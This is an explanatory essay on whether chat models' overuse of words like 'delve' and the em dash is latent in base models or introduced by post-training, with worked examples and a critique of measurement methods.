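# Whether post-training introduces a word preference or sharpens one latent in the base model

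## Base models, post-training and overused words

Chat models, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, use some English words far more often than people do. In scientific writing the well-known examples are "delve", "intricate" and "nuanced". The excess is odd, because these models learned English from text that people wrote, and a program trained to predict human text ought to use "delve" about as often as people do. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, called this the puzzle of lexical overrepresentation and put numbers on it. They took 10,000 abstracts from 2020 out of PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise each one, and then had it write a fresh abstract of about 200 words from the summary. They also gave the same summaries to GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model. Some of their counts, in occurrences per million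 words:

| Word | PubMed | arXiv abstracts | Wikipedia | ChatGPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 0.32 | 3.20 | 0.53 | 183.17 | 23.01 |
| intricate | 6.22 | 17.87 | 2.13 | 163.04 | 316.14 |
| underscores | 4.91 | 4.95 | 0.90 | 60.39 | 1048.94 |
| surpasses | 1.04 | 11.16 | 0.40 | 4.03 | 4.24 |

The human corpora are included to address the objection that ChatGPT simply reproduces its training data. Outsiders do not know what that data was, but most of the 21 words that Juzek and Ward studied are rare in every collection they checked. The word in the last row, "surpasses", is an exception. ChatGPT-3.5 uses it four times as often as PubMed authors but well under half as often as arXiv abstracts do, so whether it counts as overused depends on the comparison text. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a raw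 frequency means little without a baseline from text that serves a similar purpose. The choice of baseline hardly matters for "delves", since ChatGPT's rate is more than fifty times the highest human rate.

The favoured words also change from model to model. "Delves" fell by a factor of eight between the two OpenAI models in the table, while "underscores" rose seventeenfold. Two years on, the phrase "rather than" annoys reviewers. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI models write papers from the titles and abstracts of 200 computational linguistics papers from 2019. The originals use "rather than" about 110 times per million words, compared with about 80 for GPT-4o and 1,980 for GPT-6-sol. Models overuse certain words in other languages too. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) ranks the overused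 words in each language, with "align" and "crucial" on the English list.

### From probabilities to word counts

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed list. Given the text so far, it assigns every token on the list a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to one. Common words are usually single tokens. A rarer word may take two or three, and its probability in a context *c* is then a product:

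$$P(\text{word} \mid c) = P(t_1 \mid c) \times P(t_2 \mid c, t_1) \times \dots$$

Suppose a model's tokenizer splits "delve" into "del" and "ve". If the model gives "del" a probability of 0.02 and then "ve" a probability of 0.5, the probability of "delve" is 0.01. Using the probability of "del" alone would double the estimate, because it includes other words that start with "del", such as "deliberate".

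To produce text, the software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats. It usually adjusts the probabilities before each draw. A setting called temperature raises each of them to the power 1/*T* and rescales them to add up to one, so a temperature below 1 favours tokens that were already likely. At *T* = 0.6, for example, two words at 60% and 40% become about 66% and 34%. Another setting, top-p, excludes the least likely tokens. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled all their models at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which limits each draw to the smallest set of tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. With these settings, a word at 1% may never appear, however many samples one takes. Word counts therefore depend on the sampling settings as well as the model,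 so two models should be compared at the same settings.

The usual unit for such counts is occurrences per million words, or opm:

$$\text{opm}(w) = \frac{\text{count}(w)}{N} \times 10^6$$

where *N* is the number of words in the text. An opm figure mixes two things, how often a context comes up where the word would fit and how likely the word is once it does. Take an invented model whose output contains, in every million words, 2,000 places where "delve" would serve. At a probability of 0.01 in each, the model produces about 20 opm. If training raises the probability to 0.10, the count goes to 200.

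Log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), is a better scale for the probability itself. A change from 0.01 to 0.10 raises the odds from 1 in 99 to 1 in 9, a factor of 11, or 2.4 in natural logarithms. The same factor raises a word that starts at 0.50 to about 0.92. In opm, the first word grows tenfold and the second less than doubles, although the shift in odds is identical. Ratios of opm thus make rare words look like the ones that training changed most. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) used log-odds ratios to compare human-written texts with versions that GPT models had edited. "Delve" ranked at or near the top for the early models but was much weaker for GPT-5.

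### What each stage of training can do to a word

Developers train a chat model in stages, of which pretraining is the first and by far the largest. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the Allen Institute for AI's model family of the same name, which was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly web pages and other material from crawled sources. At each position in the text, the training algorithm adjusts the model so that the token that actually came next becomes slightly more probable. Over enough text, the probability of "delve" after a given kind of opening moves toward the share of such openings that "delve" followed in the training text. So a word can be rare in the whole corpus and still be the most likely choice after "This article...".

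Pretraining data is also no longer purely human. Juzek and Ward found that "delves" rose from 0.21 occurrences per million words in PubMed abstracts from 2020 to 14.38 in those from early 2024, presumably because scientists were writing with ChatGPT. Yakura and colleagues estimate that "delve" was about 44% more frequent than expected even in unscripted speech on science and technology podcasts some 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, before it fell back. A model pretrained on text from those years can pick up ChatGPT's vocabulary without any post-training of its own.

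Midtraining continues the same next-token prediction on a smaller and more carefully chosen collection of text. For Olmo 3, it covers 100 billion tokens of code, mathematics and question answering, and Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and reasoning traces to prepare the model for later stages. They release the base model after a further stage of training on long documents. An Olmo 3 base model has therefore already been trained on assistant-style text, and a word it favours may come from that text.

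Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model. It starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses to users' requests. These examples often come from other models. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the roughly 2.2 million SFT examples for Olmo 3 Instruct, the conversational version, include responses from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. GPT-3.5 produced the 183 opm of "delves", so imitation alone could pass a word from one company's chat model to another's. SFT can also make a word more common when it is rare in the examples. If SFT teaches the model to answer in formal expository prose, the words that the base model already associated with formal prose become more frequent.

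Preference tuning uses pairs of responses to the same request, one marked as better. In one version, the developer trains a reward model to predict how well raters would like a response, then trains the chat model to raise that score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chat model on the pairs themselves, making the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. A word that appears more often in chosen responses can become more common as a result, whether or not any rater noticed it. Half of Olmo 3's preference pairs, according to *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), were made without a judge, by treating an answer from Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B as better than one from a much smaller model. Any word the larger model uses more often then counts as a mark of the better answer. According to earlier research cited in the same paper, DPO can either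 concentrate probability on outputs that were already likely or move it to unrelated ones, so a word's rise under DPO does not show where the preference came from.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a reward model or an automatic checker scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning relies largely on checkable rewards, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Such a check doesn't assess vocabulary, but the update normally applies to the whole response, so a word that happens to appear in many correct answers can become more probable too. A word that the model never samples gets no direct reinforcement. Many recipes also penalise the model for moving far from the reference model it started from, which tends to keep word probabilities near their old values, but Olmo 3's recipe has no such penalty.

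### Sharpened or introduced

A chat model may overuse "delve" for either of two reasons. The base model may already have favoured "delve" over words like "explore" in contexts where an assistant would use it, and post-training sharpened that preference by making likely responses even likelier. Alternatively, the base model may have had no such preference, and the post-training data or reward introduced one by favouring the word. A mixture is also possible, in which the base model slightly favours the word and the post-training data or reward strengthens that preference.

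Experiments with single words can seem to support both explanations, even for one model. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 language models to "pick a word", and 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Parikh then gave the same prompt to successive checkpoints (saved versions) of Olmo 3.1 32B. The base model never answered "serendipity" in 199 valid attempts. After SFT it was the top answer, with 27 of 198, and its share then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. This suggests that SFT introduced the word, although zero in 199 is still compatible with a base-model probability of 1%. Parikh also gave the models 96 prompts of this kind, most of them naming a category such as trees or tools, and compared the probabilities of the half-dozen or so most popular answers. In 56 to 68% of cases, the base models already ranked the overall favourite first, against 17%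 by chance. For those answers, post-training had an existing preference to sharpen.

What a developer should fix depends on which explanation is correct. If the example responses are full of "delve", the developer can rewrite or filter them. If raters prefer the word or a reward model scores it higher, cleaning the examples won't remove that preference, and the developer has to correct the preference pairs or the score. If post-training merely sharpens a preference from pretraining, the examples and the reward need not be biased towards the word, and almost any training that concentrates probability would make it more frequent. The developer can then change the pretraining data, make post-training concentrate probability less, or deliberately counteract the preference for the word.

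The distinction also matters for predicting whether a different base model, given the same post-training, would develop the same habit. A preference introduced by post-training should depend mostly on the data and the reward, whereas a sharpened one should depend on the base model. I know of no experiment that applies the same post-training to different base models and compares how often they use "delve".

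The closest evidence concerns reward models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), the highest-scoring words at the end of training include "Wonder" and "Possibility" for a reward model built on Google's Gemma, "LOVE" and "LIFE" for one built on Meta's Llama, and "Create" and "Learning" for one built on Qwen. This suggests that the base model matters, though a reward model's score for an isolated word is only indirect evidence of what a chat model writes. Applying the same post-training to two different base models would also be hard to interpret if both had learned from much the same web pages, since they might already share a preference for the word.

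### Which models outsiders can examine

Distinguishing between the explanations requires access to the base model, and the companies behind the leading closed models have not released theirs. In 2024, Juzek and Ward could not get the measurements they needed from any version of ChatGPT from GPT-3 onward, so they used Llama 2 as a stand-in. For their follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), they compared the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 because, by their account, Meta was the only major developer that had released both at the time. Such a comparison shows the total effect of post-training but not the effect of each stage.

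Newer open model families allow a closer look. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5 as families with known training data and a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) adds Tülu 3, a documented post-training recipe that the Allen Institute applied to Llama 3.1. Olmo 3 is especially useful because several lines of post-training start from one base model, including a set called RL-Zero that uses reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO first. The order of its stages still needs some care, since Olmo 3 Instruct begins SFT from a checkpoint that had already gone through SFT on reasoning traces. Openness is also often partial, as with Qwen 3 32B, which supplied answers for many of Olmo 3's preference pairs but has no released base model.

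Open models do not always have the habit researchers want to explain. When Zamaraeva and colleagues ran three post-trained checkpoints of Tülu 3 through their paper-writing task, "rather than" appeared in a minority of papers at every stage, with no increase after SFT. *Not X, but When* (2026) reports a similar gap between commercial and open models for a contrastive construction in Mandarin. Human writers used it 0.94 times per 10,000 characters and the commercial models between 2.38 and 8.68 times, while ten of twelve open checkpoints stayed below 0.5. For habits like these, open checkpoints can show how a given kind of training affects a word in general, but conclusions about a closed model rest on analogy.

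## What it means for a word preference to be latent, sharpened or introduced

A language model turns scores into probabilities with a function that never returns exactly zero, so it gives every word some probability in every context, even if sampling settings such as top-p keep some words out of the output. "The base model could already say it" is therefore true of any word. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, consider this kind of possibility too weak a test of what post-training adds. They write about capabilities, such as solving a mathematics problem, but the same difficulty applies to words. Without a narrower definition of "latent", every word preference of a chat model would count as latent in its base model, and none could count as introduced by post-training.

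The debate over the superficial alignment hypothesis ran into this problem. The hypothesis holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that post-training merely brings them to the surface. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., 2026) points out that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely. Supporters offered several seemingly unrelated kinds of evidence, while critics read the terms more strictly and found the hypothesis incomplete.

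Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or amplifies them depends on the base model's state. Qu therefore proposes measuring and classifying the base model before looking at any post-training results. The same order makes sense for word preferences, because anyone who has already seen the chat model's output can pick the definition of "latent" that gives the answer they want.

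### Four criteria for a latent preference

The criteria below run roughly from weak to strong, and passing each one is evidence for something different.

A word is **within reach** if the model gives it a non-negligible probability in the contexts concerned. Li and Liu call the set of things a model can practically produce on a finite budget its accessible support. To have a 95% chance of seeing a word at least once, a researcher needs about 3,000 draws if its probability is 1 in 1,000, and about 3 million if it is 1 in a million. As Qu notes, no finite sample can distinguish a tiny probability from zero, so the researcher has to choose a minimum probability. A word above this minimum will appear in the model's own responses often enough for reinforcement learning to reward it. Most ordinary words exceed this minimum, so being within reach doesn't amount to a preference.

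A word preference can be called latent if the base model uses the word more than people do in matching text. Juzek and Ward's Llama 3.2 study produced suitable text for testing this. They cut 9,853 PubMed abstracts in half and had the base and Instruct versions continue each one from its first half, with the real second halves as a human baseline. The base model used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, which is only one or two uses in 2.3 million words, so it shows no sign of favouring the word. Instruct used it 51.4 times per million. Instruct used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and 813 of them also exceeded the human rate. Testing for a latent preference would instead require comparing the base model with the human baseline, which the same three sets of text would allow.

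Base models may overuse few words compared with human writers. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared models with human texts on six dimensions of style and found that a base version of Llama 3.1 was the best overall match in English. When a base model does overuse a word, that is evidence that the overuse began before post-training.

A word is **near the top** when it is the base model's first choice, or close to it, at the positions where the chat model uses it. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) developed the standard measurement in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. A chat model answers a question, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, the researchers give the base model the same preceding text and check where it ranks the chat model's token. Across 1,000 examples with Llama 2, the token was the base model's first choice 77.7%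 of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The rest were mostly stylistic, such as "However" and "Thank". *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated the measurement on reasoning and mathematics problems, where 78.9% of positions kept the base model's first choice after SFT and 95.1% did after GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

Figures like these suggest that post-training changes very little, but they are limited evidence about overused words. The base model is continuing an answer that the chat model began, so the chat model has already set the tone. Many positions also leave hardly any choice, such as those in the middle of a long word. *Nudging* (2024) found that base and chat models disagree more often where the base model is uncertain, which is likely the case where "delve" competes with "explore" and "examine". An overused word's rank in the base model matters most at such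 positions. If the word ranks first there, sharpening alone could have made it more frequent.

A preference is **promptable** if a few examples or a suitable prompt bring it out without any training. Lin and colleagues gave base models a general instruction and three example answers, and the strongest models matched or beat some post-trained versions on their tests. A test for a word preference must use examples that don't contain the word, because the model could otherwise copy it. Lin and colleagues had rewritten their example answers to open by affirming the question and close with an engaging summary, so a base model that writes such a summary may be copying the examples.

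It is also unclear how much prompting is acceptable when testing whether a preference is latent. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure how many bits of program a base model needs to reach a given performance. For some tasks 151 kilobytes were enough, but they decline to say what size counts as "superficial" because they see no principled cut-off. Length is an even worse guide for word preferences, since an instruction as short as "use 'delve' often" would bring out a preference for any word it named. If clean examples make the base model use the word more often, the model associates that word with the way assistants write.

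### One word, four verdicts

Suppose a chat model writes book reviews, and 45% of the adjectives it uses to praise the prose are "luminous". All the figures here are invented.

| Criterion | Threshold set beforehand | Base model | Latent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within reach | at least 0.1% | 4% | yes |
| Above human use | more than the 5% found in human reviews | 4% | no |
| Near the top | among the first three choices | fourth, after "vivid" (30%), "lyrical" (22%) and "clear" (15%) | no |
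| Promptable | at least 20% after three example reviews without the word | 25%, ahead of "vivid" at 20% | yes |

One researcher could report from these measurements that the base model already had the preference, and another that post-training introduced it, without either making a mistake.

The table also shows that a word can meet one criterion without meeting the others. "Luminous" responds to prompting although it is neither above human use nor near the top of the model's choices. A word can also be near the top without being above human use, or the reverse. If the base model chose the word 40% of the time and human reviewers 45%, it would be the model's first choice but still less common than in human writing. If the base model chose it 4% of the time and people 1%, the model would use it four times as often as people do and still rank it fourth.

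The criterion should therefore depend on the claim. Showing that pretraining caused the overuse requires the comparison with human text, while showing that sharpening caused it requires the ranking, because sharpening helps words already ahead. Either way, the context has to match. The chat model writes its reviews in an assistant's manner, so the prompted figure of 25% is arguably a fairer starting point than the 4% from a bare review.

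### Causes and outcomes

Training can change a word's probability through sharpening or through a word-specific push. Sharpening makes likely words more likely, so in the bare review it would make "luminous" rarer, since "vivid" is far more probable. A word-specific push comes from data or a reward that favours the word itself, and it can make the word more likely whatever its initial rank.

A preference is introduced if the chat model has it in contexts where the base model, by the stated criterion, had none. A push can produce that outcome, but it can also add to a latent preference.

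Comparing the base model with human text can misclassify a sharpened preference as an introduced one. If people and the base model both choose a word 40% of the time, the base model has no latent preference by the human-use criterion. If sharpening alone then raises the model's rate to 60%, the preference counts as introduced, even though nothing in the training favoured the word. The human-use criterion alone therefore can't distinguish sharpening from training that favours the word.

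Li and Liu give an equation that separates what a model inherits from what the reward adds. It applies to reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$\log\frac{q(a)}{q(b)} = \log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)} + \frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}$$

Suppose two versions of a response differ only in whether they use "luminous" or "vivid", which have probabilities of 4% and 30% before training. The natural log of the ratio of these probabilities is about −2.0. If the strength of the penalty, β, is 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.2 for "luminous" adds 0.2/0.1 = 2.0, which makes the two words about equally likely after training. An advantage of 0.4 makes "luminous" more likely than "vivid" by about the same ratio by which it was less likely before. A small but consistent difference in reward can thus reverse a large inherited preference, and Li and Liu note that the switch can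 look sudden.

The equation describes the ideal end point of training, which real runs only approach. It doesn't cover recipes without the penalty, such as Olmo 3's. Li and Liu use the base model as the reference. If reinforcement learning starts from an SFT checkpoint instead, the "inherited" term includes any change SFT made to the model's preference for the word.

When several causes affect the use of one word, it is natural to assign each a share of the effect. In the invented example, the odds of "luminous" against "vivid" are 4 to 30 in the bare review. Suppose they are 3 to 1 in the chat model, a 22-fold increase. Prompting alone raises the odds to 1.25 to 1, a factor of 9.4. Most of the increase therefore needs no training, and a factor of 2.4 remains.

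Suppose that sharpening squares the odds between any two words. If sharpening came first, it raised the odds from 1.25 to about 1.56, and a push then multiplied them by 1.9. If the push came first, a factor of 1.4 was enough, because sharpening then magnified its effect. On a logarithmic scale, the push accounts for about three quarters of the remaining increase if it came second and little more than a third if it came first. A share is therefore meaningful only under an assumed order of events, and it would also change with a different rival word. Juzek and Ward expected in 2024 that several factors contribute to overuse, and warned that apportioning responsibility among them is "not straightforward".

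### The em dash in Llama 3.1

The em dash is probably the best-known mark of AI writing. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, traces it to Markdown, a plain-text notation that uses hash signs for headings and hyphens for lists. In this account, models trained on Markdown-heavy text learn that dashes mark boundaries. When a user asks for plain prose, headings and bullet points disappear, but the em dash stays because it is also ordinary punctuation. Post-training amplifies or suppresses this habit.

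Freeburg had twelve chat models write 1,000-word essays on everyday topics. GPT-4.1 used 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.09, and two Llama models used none. Telling the models to avoid Markdown cut the rate to only 9.10 for GPT-4.1, but to 0.19 for Claude Opus 4.6.

The evidence about base models comes from one pair, Llama 3.1 8B base and its Instruct version. The base model produced 4 em dashes in 8,186 words, or 0.49 per 1,000, and the Instruct version produced none in 9,241. Freeburg concludes that a latent tendency to use em dashes exists before post-training.

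Freeburg gives no intervals for these counts. If em dashes occur independently, the base model's 4 in 8,186 words are compatible with any rate from 0.13 to 1.25 per 1,000 words (a 95% interval), and the Instruct model's 0 in 9,241 words with any rate up to 0.40, so the ranges overlap. If both models used em dashes at the same rate, all four would fall in the base model's text about one time in twenty. The true uncertainty is larger, because em dashes often come in pairs and some essays contain more of them than others. However, the drop is more certain than these two samples alone would make it, because the same Instruct model also produced no em dashes in roughly 20,000 words elsewhere in the study.

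The base model clearly meets only the weakest of the four criteria. Its four em dashes show that it can produce the mark, but it can surely produce commas and semicolons too. Freeburg's human sample, eight published essays totaling 57,232 words, averaged 3.23 em dashes per 1,000 words. At that rate, the base model's text would have contained about 26 em dashes rather than four. Even the top of the base model's interval is less than half the human average. The comparison is rough, because the human essays were criticism, journalism and technical writing, and their rates ranged from 0.33 to 17.12. Still, nothing here suggests that the base model overuses em dashes.

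The study did not test the other two criteria. Freeburg counted characters in finished text and did not check how the base model ranked the em dash at the places where one would fit. Freeburg also did not give the base model example answers to see whether it would use more dashes when writing like an assistant. The base model produced 28 Markdown features, such as headings and bullet points, against 5 for Instruct. That supports the claim that pretraining teaches formatting, but it doesn't connect the formatting to the dashes.

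Freeburg's best argument is that post-training can only select from what pretraining supplies, even if raters' taste may explain why it selected the em dash. This argument doesn't depend on high counts. It is right for reinforcement learning, where 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words would be plenty, because about two in five 1,000-word responses would contain at least one for a reward to act on. SFT is different because its example responses can introduce em dashes that the model would rarely produce itself. Availability also doesn't explain why training favored the em dash over the semicolon, since both were available. Freeburg's answer is that Markdown had already disposed models towards dashes, but we would then expect a base model to use more of them than people do, and this one used about 15% of the human average.

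Llama is also an awkward choice for studying amplification, since its post-training removed the em dash. Freeburg acknowledges this and says a better test would use a base model from a family whose chat models overuse it. Comparing companies can't replace that test, because their base models differ as well as their post-training.

Freeburg also admits that the account is hard to falsify. It can explain a chat model that uses many em dashes by saying that post-training amplified the tendency, and one that uses none by saying that post-training suppressed it. A model family trained on very little Markdown would test the account, because its base model should use few em dashes if the account is correct.

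### Rival explanations of the em dash

Goedecke, in *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, also looks for the cause in pretraining, but points to old books. By Goedecke's account, GPT-3.5 did not use em dashes, while GPT-4o used about ten times as many as its predecessor. Between those two models, AI companies began scanning printed books, which Goedecke guesses were older on average than the pirated books used before. Dashes in English peaked around 1860 at about 0.35% of the word count, only some 30 to 40% above the 0.25 to 0.275% of recent decades. A base model trained only on Victorian prose, and matching its dash rate, would use about 3.5 dashes per 1,000 words. That is a third of GPT-4.1's rate, so something would still have to amplify the habit. Goedecke calls the theory largely speculation and wonders why a model trained on such books doesn't sound more like *Moby-Dick*.

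Other explanations hold that post-training pushes models toward em dashes. Raters may like them because they sound conversational or educated. Freeburg objects that other marks of educated prose, such as semicolons, don't resist formatting instructions in the same way, but the study counted only em dashes and Markdown features. A narrower explanation attributes the preference to the dialect of African raters. Goedecke finds evidence against this in a collection of Nigerian English, where em dashes equaled only 0.022% of the word count, less than a tenth of the general rate.

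According to 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said in an interview that his team had added more em dashes because users liked them, and that there were now too many. If that is accurate, OpenAI deliberately pushed the model toward em dashes, but it may have been strengthening a latent preference. Checking this would require counting em dashes in the output of the base model behind GPT-4o, which OpenAI has not released.

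## Measuring the word in the base model

Anyone can count how often an open model's base version uses the word, but OpenAI's secrecy prevents outsiders from doing this for GPT-4o. The result depends on which checkpoint the researcher uses as the baseline, which prompts they give it and what they measure.

### The baseline checkpoint

The baseline should show how likely the word was before the model learned from any assistant-style text. A finished base model may not provide this baseline, since midtraining mixes such as Olmo 3's include instruction data and recent web pages include chatbot output. Languages other than English are affected too. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) follows chatbot-associated vocabulary through August 2026 and finds that the Korean signal developed mainly in the later years of the series. It also tracks how the marker words change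 between generations of chat models, so two base models with different cutoff dates may have learned different marker words.

Some pretraining text comes from language models by design. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) examines ways of having a language model rewrite web pages for pretraining, for example as tutorials. One setup, using Llama 3.2, produced about 10.5 million documents. An audit searched the rewritten text for ten-word runs copied from benchmark questions and found very few. Such an audit can't detect the rewriting model's vocabulary habits, which a base model would pick up from the text.

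Measuring an earlier checkpoint as well, ideally the last one before midtraining, can show whether midtraining introduced the preference. If the word is rare there and common in the finished base model, the preference is still latent in the base model, but it came from the midtraining mix. If the earlier checkpoint already favours the word, midtraining isn't the source, though chatbot text in the web crawl still could be. An older model whose training data ends before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 can help check for that, although it will also differ from the newer model in other ways. Human comparison texts must also predate ChatGPT, which is why Juzek and Ward chose abstracts from 2020.

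### Prompts a base model can handle

*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) describes base models as text-completion models that often struggle to follow instructions. According to Lin and colleagues, a base model given a bare question may repeat it, invent further questions, add background or answer in a form that people dislike. A count of "delve" in invented questions is therefore a poor baseline for "delve" in answers.

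Having the model continue a text, as Juzek and Ward did with halved abstracts, avoids the problem. This task suits a base model, keeps the topic roughly constant and provides human text for comparison. Its weakness is that it measures use of the word in documents, while users encounter it in conversation.

Example answers bring the base model closer to conversation. They shouldn't contain the word or imitate an assistant's manner, since the model may copy either. But very terse answers, like the bare list of energy sources that Lin and colleagues give as a plain example, leave no room for a word like "delve". Full-length answers by human writers are a reasonable compromise. The same examples can hinder the chat model. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) gave no examples to any of their models in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* because the chat versions of Llama 2 had trouble following the format.

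A chat template, which marks where the user's and assistant's turns begin and end, is the riskiest way to prompt the base model. A base model that was never trained on the markers will treat them as odd text, while one trained on them in midtraining may switch into an assistant's style. Lin and colleagues had more success with a simple Markdown-style template, which shows the base model where an answer should start and end.

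No single prompt is neutral, so it helps to try at least two. If the base model uses a word twice per million words in continuations and forty times per million after example answers, the result should include both figures. Failed outputs can also distort the comparison. *Not X, but When* includes a check limited to prompts that both checkpoints answered successfully, so that a change in which prompts were answered successfully isn't mistaken for a change in style.

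### Three ways to measure

**Frequency in free generation** is closest to what users see. Both models write from the same prompts at the same settings, and the researcher counts the word per million words. *Not X, but When* splits such a rate, here per 10,000 characters, into three parts:

$$I = 10^4 \times \frac{A \times B}{\bar{\ell}}$$

*A* is the share of answers that contain the phrase, *B* is the average number of uses in those answers, and ℓ̄ is the average length of an answer. If a phrase appears once in every tenth answer and answers average 500 characters, the rate is 2 per 10,000 characters. If answers shrink to 250 characters and nothing else changes, the rate rises to 4. Base models often keep generating text until the software cuts them off, so length differences are likely.

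**Log-odds at fixed positions** avoid sampling altogether. The researcher collects human texts, finds places where the word or one of its synonyms occurs, and cuts each text just before that place. Each model then supplies the probability of every candidate:

$$\text{log-odds}(w \mid c) = \log \frac{P(w \mid c)}{\sum_{s} P(s \mid c)}$$

where *c* is the preceding text and the sum runs over the synonyms. Suppose a base model gives "underscores" 1%, "highlights" 6% and "emphasizes" 3%. The odds of "underscores" are 1 to 9. If the chat model gives the three words 8%, 5% and 3%, the odds are even, and the log-odds have risen by 2.2.

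This method can detect a word with a probability of one in a million as easily as a common one. The positions should be many and varied, because how training affects a word depends on the context. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning and found "the" among the most frequent tokens at strongly changed positions. But at the great majority of places where "the" occurred, the two models barely differed.

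The probability of a word with several tokens is the product described earlier, but the researcher also has to check where the word ends. If a tokenizer builds "nuanced" from "nuance" and "d", the probability of the token "nuance" includes both the noun and the adjective. If "d" follows 70% of the time, the noun gets only about 30% of that probability. Capitalised forms, and forms with and without a preceding space, usually have separate tokens, so the researcher has to add their probabilities together.

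**Perplexity** applies to a whole text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a lower value means that the model finds the text more predictable:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

To test a word, the researcher scores a text twice, once with the word and once with a synonym. Unlike the probability at a single position, these scores also reflect how well the rest of the text fits the word. The total difference in log-probability is a better figure to report than the per-token average, because averaging over the text hides the difference. Suppose the word has a quarter of the synonym's probability and the probabilities of all other tokens are unaffected. The log-probability of the text falls by 1.39, but in a text of 200 tokens that is 0.007 per token, which raises perplexity by only 0.7%.

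Sampling settings affect only free generation, where they can hide a rare word completely. For example, three candidate words might have probabilities of 60%, 38% and 2% in the base model and 56%, 36% and 8% in the chat model. With top-p at 0.95, the base model never produces the third word, because the first two already total 98%. In the chat model they total 92%, so the third word stays in and appears 8% of the time. From the counts, post-training would appear to have introduced the word, although it only quadrupled the word's probability. Temperature also distorts the comparison. At a temperature of 0.6 without top-p, the third word's probability would rise elevenfold, from 0.23% to 2.6%.

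Sampling at temperature 1 with no top-p limit removes both distortions. Meng and colleagues use truncated probabilities to compare how two models behave in practice, and full probabilities to measure how likely a token was. Whether a preference was latent is a question about how likely a token was, so the full probabilities are the ones to use.

### Different contexts or different choices

A higher count can come from a change of topic or register, or from different choices in the same context. Over many positions, the probability of a word *w* is

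$$P(w) = \sum_{c} P(c)\, P(w \mid c)$$

where *P*(*c*) is the share of positions with context *c*. In the invented example below, both models use "nuanced" equally often within each kind of passage.

| Kind of passage | "Nuanced" per million words, both models | Share of base model's text | Share of chat model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting results | 1 | 95% | 50% |
| Interpreting results | 100 | 5% | 50% |

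The base model's overall rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100, or about 6 per million. The chat model's is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 100, or about 50. The rate rises more than eightfold only because the chat model writes more interpretation; the two models are equally likely to use the word in any given passage.

If both factors change, the difference splits into two sums:

$$\Delta P(w) = \sum_{c} \Delta P(c)\, \bar{P}(w \mid c) + \sum_{c} \bar{P}(c)\, \Delta P(w \mid c)$$

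The bars mark averages of the two models' values. Suppose the chat model also uses "nuanced" twice as often as the base model in each kind of passage, bringing its overall rate to 101 per million. The change in contexts then accounts for 67 of the 95-per-million rise, and the change in choice accounts for 28. Averaging is a convention. Without it, the sizes of the two parts would depend on which change was counted first, as in any such split.

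The boundary between context and choice depends on how much of the preceding text counts as context. If all of it does, each word a model chooses becomes part of the context for the next. Meng and colleagues showed how much a few early choices can affect the text that follows. As a base model worked on competition mathematics problems, they replaced some of its tokens with those of a version trained by reinforcement learning, at places where the two models' predictions differed strongly. Replacing fewer than 4% of the tokens raised accuracy from about 8% to 25%, the level of the trained version.

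The same technique would also work for vocabulary. A chat model could write the first sentence of each text, and the base model could write the rest. If the base model then used "nuanced" nearly as often as the chat model does, most of the chat model's excess use of the word would come from the register of the opening, and little from a preference for the word at the places where it appears.

For some expressions, a researcher can also check whether the context called for them. *Not X, but When* sorts uses of a Mandarin phrase meaning "not X, but Y" by whether anything in the context made X worth rejecting. Nothing did in 52.8% of 307 uses by commercial models, compared with 33.3% of 33 uses by human writers. If the models used the phrase more only because their answers had more misconceptions to correct, these shares should match, so the gap suggests that the models also choose the phrase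 more readily when it isn't needed. With so few human uses, however, the human share could be anywhere from about 20% to 50%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 assigned the labels, and the researchers then audited them.

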